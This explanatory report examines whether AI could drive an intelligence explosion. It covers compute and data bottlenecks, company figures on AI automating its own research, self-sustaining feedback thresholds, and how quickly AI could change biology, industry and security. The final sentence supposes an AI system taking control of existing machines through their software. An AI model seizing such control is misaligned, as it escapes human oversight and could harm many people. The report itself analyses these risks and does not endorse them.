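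Long training runs would therefore matter most at the beginning, before researchers had found many ways to make training more efficient. Some steps may be harder to shorten. For instance, if a model learns from attempts at tasks that take hours, each round of learning can't be completed until those attempts finish. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such processes would slow AI research, or how far companies could avoid them.

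### Shortage of data

Models have learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. More intelligent researchers can't fix this by thinking harder, because the missing information may not exist anywhere yet.

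In mathematics and programming, models can use reinforcement learning to produce their own training data by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has to write a solution, so a model can learn to solve problems that no person has solved.

This works because the checks are fast and cheap. If a code test takes one minute and an experiment on living cells takes a week, the company can run about 10,000 tests in a row during one experiment. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but each needs materials and equipment, and the results may be ambiguous. Chan and colleagues therefore think progress in biology might have to rely more on slow and expensive evidence from the real world. AI might become far better than people at programming while its knowledge of biology improved much more slowly.

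An explosion in AI research doesn't need biological data, since AI agents can change a program, measure whether it runs faster, and learn from the result within minutes. But testing whether a new training method will improve a company's next large model takes much longer and requires far more compute. For the most important questions in AI research, a shortage of compute may therefore be the reason data is scarce.

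### Which limits would stop an explosion?

Compute is the most likely of these limits to stop a software-driven explosion completely. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast they can work. Progress then slows as ideas become harder to find, however large the AI workforce becomes. The slowdown would be greater if improvements depended on scale. Tasks that AI can't do would stop the explosion only if AI stopped getting better at some essential part of research. Otherwise they would delay the acceleration, as would long training runs. A shortage of data would probably confine it to fields where results are easy to check.

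An explosion could begin with a dangerous burst of progress even if limited compute later stopped it. Suppose that software now doubles in quality every 4.5 months, that research can run at no more than 16 times today's pace, and that each doubling in quality halves the growth rate. If research reaches that ceiling immediately, software becomes 16 times better in about six months, compared with 18 months at today's rate. After that, progress is slower than it is now. With a ceiling of 2 times today's pace, software only doubles before progress falls below today's rate, which takes a little over three months. The slowdown assumes that the company never gets more chips. It would keep buying them, so progress would continue at a rate that depended on how quickly the supply grew.

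AI companies hold much of the evidence that could settle these questions. Yearly figures for research compute and training compute would replace the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. The experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed would also help, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

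Tadepalli thinks the most valuable number to know is how fast leading models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In his model, knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. He also notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. If the company released the individual ratings every few months, outside researchers could see whether AI was gradually learning the hardest tasks or failing at the same ones each time.

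## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. News reports often confuse four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research work it leads, how much it speeds up a particular task, and how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Only faster overall improvement would show that the feedback loop is already working, but it is the hardest of the four to measure.

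AI can write all of a company's code without making its progress much faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of coding, and AI takes over the coding and cuts that part to 6 hours, an 80 percent reduction. The project now takes 76 hours, so it goes about 1.3 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.4 times faster. Overall progress speeds up even less, because research also needs chips. If labour accounts for a third of the research effort, the share implied by Ho and Whitfill's weights, a 1.3-fold gain in labour speeds up progress by about 10 percent.

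| Measure | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 100% |
| Share of research work led by AI | 30% |
| Speed of coding | 5 times |
| Speed of the whole project | 1.3 times |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.1 times |

### Share of code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

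The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, it alone produced 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output, so most of its code was code that people wouldn't otherwise have written. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they were useful but shouldn't be counted as four years of progress.

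Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their work, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, but few people would conclude that software is improving 14 times as fast. OpenAI reports that its contributors ship several times as much code as before 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, the company cautions that writing more lines of code doesn't translate directly into research progress.

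### Share of research work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as coding. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

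These percentages are compatible with very different gains in speed. Suppose they are shares of working time, that supervising the work Claude leads takes a tenth as long as doing it, and that the last 10 percent of the work takes as long as before. The result then depends on the 64 percent in which Claude collaborates:

| Time the collaborative work now takes | Speedup of all the work |
|---|---|
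| as long as before | 1.3 times |
| half as long | 2.2 times |
| a fifth as long | 3.9 times |

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. The Ukrainian report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* states that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful runs over the previous six months. That fits Naam's finding that the agents' reliability on real work has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied.

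Success also varies widely with the type of work. In OpenAI's November update, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run, 35 percent of attempts to launch one and 25 percent of attempts to write the software that runs finished models. In the broader categories TechRadar gives, the rates were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The rise in success over the year is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

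By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. An agent-workday measures only how long an agent runs, so eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

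### Speed on a single task

The largest reported speedups come from narrow tests. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

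Anthropic warns that a real training run would not get this speedup, since the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. If one component takes up half of a run's computing time, making it 52 times faster cuts the total time by only about half. A component that already uses half of its chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring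 rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is closer to the judgment that AI seems to lack. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models suggests that they are getting better at choosing next steps, but the test doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the 64 percent comes only from moments when the researcher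 had chosen badly.

### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded additional work such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic considers the answer plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

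Other evidence points to a smaller gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. Those developers used early-2025 tools, so the result doesn't rule out large gains from much better models a year later. But it makes people's impressions of their own speed harder to trust, and Anthropic itself refers to METR research showing that developers can overestimate their gains.

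OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. A team that would trade ten people without agents for six with them values each person with agents at about 1.7 people without. If progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, the agents make the team about 1.3 times as productive. These answers are hypothetical, and losing colleagues does damage that lasts beyond three months. Still, they imply a much smaller gain than Anthropic's fourfold estimate. They also imply that researchers value a day of an agent's work at roughly a tenth of a day of a person's.

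A different question produced a more favourable answer. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. The sample is small, but the gap between the two results suggests that answers depend heavily on what people are asked to compare.

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its models. Researchers on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said that people had come up with every central idea and AI had helped implement them. Researchers on the same stage for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and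 safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Independent studies of AI's research ability also show mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite one by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both judgment and execution when AI attempted research on its own. High ratings for ideas are weaker evidence than completed research would be, because an idea that reads well may fail when someone tests it.

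Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never develops good research judgment. It says that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. If people only choose research directions, each of them can direct far more work. The argument is sound but incomplete, because more output helps only if the company can tell which of it is worth keeping. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

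### Has overall progress sped up?

OpenAI expects that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of research activity. One of these measures, the number of experiments per active researcher, reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more compute by then. Finding out whether AI is making AI improve faster requires looking at the models themselves.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version, which includes some of its internal tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The faster rate could reflect a modest acceleration, the difference in benchmarks, or both.

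Cunningham and colleagues find that tripling training compute adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 points, and efficiency has grown about threefold, which would add another 7. This rough calculation gives an expected total of 17 points a year without a new feedback loop. A large acceleration, such as a doubling in the speed of software progress, would raise the total to about 24.

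Neither measured rate is near 24, so a doubling of software progress doesn't show up in these scores. A smaller speedup could easily be hidden in them. Any speedup would also show up late, because research that AI speeds up in October can't raise scores until it goes into a new model. Time horizons have been doubling faster in recent years, which is some evidence of acceleration, but developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning over the same period.

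### Figures that outsiders can't check

Nearly all the figures on automation come from companies that sell AI and want investors and recruits to believe in it. They may also want regulators to think the technology is under control, so it isn't clear whether any bias would make the figures too high or too low. Both companies have published caveats that weaken their headline claims, which counts in their favour, but nobody outside the companies can repeat the measurements.

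To build its automation index, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. If Claude tends to overrate work by other copies of Claude, the index will be too high, and only someone with access to the records could find out. Claude also judges whether Claude Code sessions succeed, and by its ratings the success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

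Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. A shared vocabulary would also help, because Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work while OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on certain tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, which companies could use when they survey staff or classify what agents do. Epoch AI accepts that even a perfect list wouldn't be enough to forecast automation.

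There are no figures for some of the most important quantities. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, compared with people and experiments. Public headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024. A cheap substitute for the randomised trials that Whitfill and Wu plan would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

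### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Whether gains in research productivity could lead to an explosion depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the work on its successors. People often call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", but some reserve the term for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that builds its successors entirely on its own. In METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group explain that they avoided the term because of this confusion.

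They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to make progress accelerate with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This can happen before AI has automated all research, if the part it does speed up matters enough. The test is whether the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

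Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and chips. Tripling effort has therefore tripled efficiency, which makes the return about 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the capabilities index. For the process to continue without more staff or chips, those 7 points must triple research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

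To estimate the actual gain, they use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave researchers no advantage at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to smaller gains and to the gain needed to reach the threshold.

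| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Research effort after efficiency triples |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 1.2 times |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 1.9 times |
| about 12 times | 3 times (the threshold) |

The 9 percent estimate is generous, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research effort, so making people four times as productive increases total effort less than fourfold.

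The threshold is less secure. One of the listed estimates is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development, not just the main training stage. If effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. METR's note calls the estimates very loose and a first draft.

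The feedback also seems to be getting stronger, though an average over 16 points might not show this. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent gain would be about 19 percent, above the threshold. Nobody has measured whether anything like this has happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

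If AI crosses the threshold, the acceleration could be brief or narrow. AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, then stall because the other parts haven't improved. Or it might become far better at writing efficient programs without becoming much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a general one.

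Progress could also accelerate while the software loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues leave this investment loop out of their estimate because it works more slowly. But a single AI company can run the loop on its own revenue, so the loop could speed up progress even if AI had little effect on the wider economy.

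## How quickly could digital expertise change the physical world?

AI could improve very quickly and still change medicine, manufacturing and transport slowly, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and work in those fields doesn't. Amodei raises this objection to his own forecast, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the additional output from adding a little more of it. Amodei gives the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots achieves little once every plane has one. He proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking, for any task, how much being smarter helps and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he lists five things that could limit progress on it.

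One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to run, and scientists often can't plan an experiment until they know the result of the last one. Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist would have the same problem, though it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

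Amodei's third limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 15 days. The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. The last limit is physical law, which sets a maximum speed for signals and a minimum energy for computation.

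Physical laws are absolute, but Amodei expects the other limits to restrict AI heavily at first and then loosen as it finds ways around them. For example, it might develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help improve the clinical trial system. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the LessWrong forum, thinks he still gives the limits too much weight, because nobody can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of them. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that a way exists or how long AI would need to find it.

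### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, a former biologist, predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He means an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, inventing methods, and directing the robots or people who do the laboratory work.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He believes they depend mainly on talent, partly because the same researchers often make several of them and many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If talent is the main constraint, many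 brilliant AI systems working on biology could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

The history of CRISPR is good evidence that the lack of an idea held up one important discovery. It is weaker evidence about biology in general, because Amodei's list contains only ideas that worked, and many others may have seemed just as clever before they failed in testing.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold speedup, a single year leaves less time for experiments that have to follow one another. If a project needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year, adding laboratories can't shorten it to one year, but any number of such projects could run in parallel and finish within ten.

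### From an idea to a drug

A hypothetical drug takes ten years to reach patients. Researchers spend two years on thinking, such as studying the disease and designing a molecule, and trials and manufacture take the other eight. An AI that did all the thinking instantly but changed nothing else would cut the total to eight years, and greater intelligence could not reduce it further.

But better thinking can also shorten the other eight years. Suppose they consist of a failed three-year trial, a three-year trial of an improved version, and two years setting up a factory.

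| What changes | Thinking | Trials | Additional time for the factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| thinking becomes instant | 0 | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| the first candidate also works | 0 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| the drug works so well that a one-year trial is enough | 0 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| the company builds the factory during the trial | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

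In this example, faster thinking saves two years, better drug candidates save five, and building the factory early saves one. A company can already build early if it is willing to lose the money when a drug fails, and that risk is easier to accept when the drug is very likely to work.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it helps. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug three times as effective needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. In his forecast for biology, he allows about a year per drug.

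The vaccines were an unusually favourable case because so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results quickly. Showing that a treatment for ageing works might take decades. Amodei notes that science could double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone knowing it by then. Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a measurement that reliably showed early on whether a treatment was slowing ageing.

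AI could work on a thousand drugs at once, but if each still took eight years, none would reach patients before the eighth year. A second generation that built on the results couldn't arrive until the sixteenth. At two years per drug, five generations would fit into a decade. Amodei's forecast therefore requires faster testing as well as more ideas.

The thousand drugs would also need enough patients and doctors for their trials. A thousand successful drugs would require testing about 10,000 candidates if one in ten succeeds, or 2,000 if half do.

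### How far bottlenecks limit research

The economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a paper written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. He models a project as many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and asks how much faster progress could be for the same research budget if the machines became infinitely productive.

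The result depends on how much poor performance at one task holds back the others. Jones's main examples combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lowest values. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, well within the range that economists have debated for AI research.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks people now do, the formula for the initial gain becomes:

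greatest speedup = 1 / [⅔ × (1 − *a*)]²

This assumes that every machine, including microscopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. Jones also considers a case where AI does only half of the tasks that don't involve labour, while laboratory equipment, buildings and materials stay as they are. That adds ⅙ inside the square brackets. The last column of the table applies this change to every row.

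| Share of people's tasks AI takes over | All machines infinitely productive | Equipment and materials unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | no limit | 36 times |

Making AI better at a few tasks therefore helps much less than enabling it to do more tasks. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks, or nearly 80 percent if the equipment doesn't improve. Jones concludes that Amodei's country of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold in a field where people still had to do most of the research tasks.

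This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast for biology, since he expects AI to perform or direct nearly everything biologists do. But an AI that tells a technician which samples to mix has taken over only the planning, and the mixing still takes as long as before. Reaching 80 percent in biology would probably require capable laboratory robots.

Jones takes his estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It looked at differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. With a somewhat higher elasticity of two-thirds, taking over 90 percent of the tasks would raise the ceiling in the middle column from 225 to 3,375.

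He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. His other example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which won its creators a Nobel Prize but hasn't greatly accelerated drug design by itself. Both are narrow tools, though, and a system that could do most of a researcher's job might have a much larger effect.

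Jones adds that slow fields would hold back the economy even if others advanced quickly. Similarly, a cure for cancer would extend life less than people might hope if heart disease and dementia remained. But he points out that a far smaller acceleration would still matter enormously. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

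### When thinking runs into physical work

In the Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) reach a similar conclusion about ordinary production. They divide the economy into physical work, which acts on the world, and intelligence work, which someone could do remotely. A restaurant needs both a cook and a recipe, and a better recipe can only improve the meal so much. They combine the two kinds of work with the same constant-elasticity formula that economists apply to labour and compute in AI research, so an elasticity below 1 again limits output. With equal weights and the paper's baseline elasticity of 0.6, output could not exceed about 2.8 times its starting level, even if intelligence work grew without limit while physical work stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, intelligence work can replace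 physical work well enough that output has no ceiling.

The baseline elasticity is a weak basis for a forecast. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly, so they borrow the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input. But factory workers supply physical work as well as judgment, so the figure may be a poor guide to how well planning can replace it.

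Assuming that physical work stays fixed is more reasonable over a few years than over decades. Kording and Marinescu note that the amount of capital in use in the United States grew by only 2.9 percent in 2024, far more slowly than the cost of AI is falling. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. But if AI learned to design and run robot factories, physical production could grow much faster than it has before.

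Even a low ceiling would allow rapid change. If output rose 2.8-fold over ten years, the economy would grow by about 11 percent a year, slightly faster than China during its boom decades. Anyone who concludes that AI will change the economy slowly also needs evidence that output would take a long time to approach the ceiling.

### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society, but gradually. They distinguish the invention of a method from innovation, which turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. For the most disruptive technologies, diffusion may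 also require new kinds of organisation, new laws and new social norms.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses language models to illustrate the steps in a technology's development and use. The models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is an innovation. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and later each person might have tailored software. A better model directly speeds up only the first step.

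The process is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that these tools often fail when doctors use them on real patients. Self-driving cars have taken longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

Some of this delay comes from the number of trials needed to show that an event is rare. To be 95 percent confident that something happens less than once in *N* attempts, a tester needs about 3*N* attempts without seeing it. Showing that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need three years. Simulations can help, but they may leave out situations that nobody expected.

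Surveys show that individuals have taken up AI very quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62 percent of people in the United States reported using it by May 2026. These figures are evidence that not all adoption is slow, but the comparison with the personal computer favors AI because people had to buy a computer, whereas they could open a chatbot on a phone they already owned.

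Use by firms is much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 percent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent did so in three or fewer business functions, so only about 8 percent of all firms used it in four or more. Among very large firms in fields such as finance and information, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

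The measured benefits have also been small. Kording and Marinescu cite a survey from late 2024 in which American users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, which came to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. The survey covered early chatbots, so it doesn't show how much firms could gain from today's much more capable agents.

The data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between using a product and reorganising work around it, but they are weaker evidence about powerful AI. Many of the delays arise because people have to build products and redesign jobs, and an AI that worked like a remote employee could do much of that itself. It could also use a firm's existing software and follow its existing instructions. But it couldn't make a regulator approve a medicine or a customer trust a driverless car, so office work would probably change much sooner than hospitals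 or roads.

### Does intelligence itself have a limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, thinks intelligence may have diminishing returns even without outside obstacles. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, little room for improvement remains. He accepts that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these by using tools.

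Smith argues that the information in the data limits how well anyone can forecast. If the best possible forecaster could call 80 percent of close elections correctly and a good human team already calls 78 percent, an AI could improve on the team by at most two percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess.

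Mathematics may be one of the exceptions. Smith contrasts AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem, with long-distance trucking, which employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. How far performance can improve beyond human ability varies by task, and nobody has measured this for most economically important work.

Smith thinks AI could greatly raise productivity even if Chollet is right, because companies can copy it. This is a strong reply for the "country of geniuses", since Amodei's definition requires only that each copy be somewhat better than the best people. A limit just above human level would rule out minds as far above us as we are above dogs, but it would still allow millions of fast copies.

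Smith also thinks AI could spread skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He says no one can fully explain how Zeiss does it, because different employees know many different small tricks. Cameras and sensors could record such work in any factory, and AI could use the recordings to suggest improvements. This would help lagging firms catch up, though each would still have to install the sensors and test the suggestions on real equipment.

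His last, more speculative suggestion is that some parts of nature may follow patterns too complicated for people to understand but regular enough for AI to use. He calls these "cloud laws". Language seems to be an example, because AI systems write fluently even though linguists never found simple rules that explain how people do it. It isn't known whether turbulence or economies work the same way.

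### Harms that don't need widespread adoption

Slow diffusion delays the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. A hospital that wants to use AI has to choose a product, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while someone who wants to attack the hospital can skip these steps. Human constraints, one of Amodei's five limits, matter much less to anyone willing to break the law. An attacker also needs only one method that works, and doesn't have to spend years showing that it is safe.

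Arpitrage's *AI*, a newsletter essay on the normal-technology view, describes the frictions as limiting AI's harms as well as its benefits. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but is much more worried about attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan are more careful than Arpitrage in their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and rest their case about misuse on society's ability to defend itself and recover.

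Cyberattacks fit this reply best. The targets are already connected to the internet, and copies of an AI system could attack many of them at once. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Slow adoption could make matters worse, because attackers could already be using AI before these organisations had adopted better defences.

AI-generated propaganda doesn't need a laboratory either, because it can reach people through their phones. But it only works if it changes what they believe or do. In a guide to their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't materialised.

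A biological attack depends much more on the physical world. AI may make the necessary information easier to find, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. Governments can intervene at these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These requirements can delay an attack or make it less likely, but they don't limit its size, because a contagious disease, once released, spreads without a factory or anyone's decision to adopt it.

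AI might design a new military robot or drone in a day, but building a million of them would take longer because it requires raw materials, energy and assembly lines. Other countries might also notice the construction. An AI system that took control of existing machines through their software would avoid most of the manufacturing delay.

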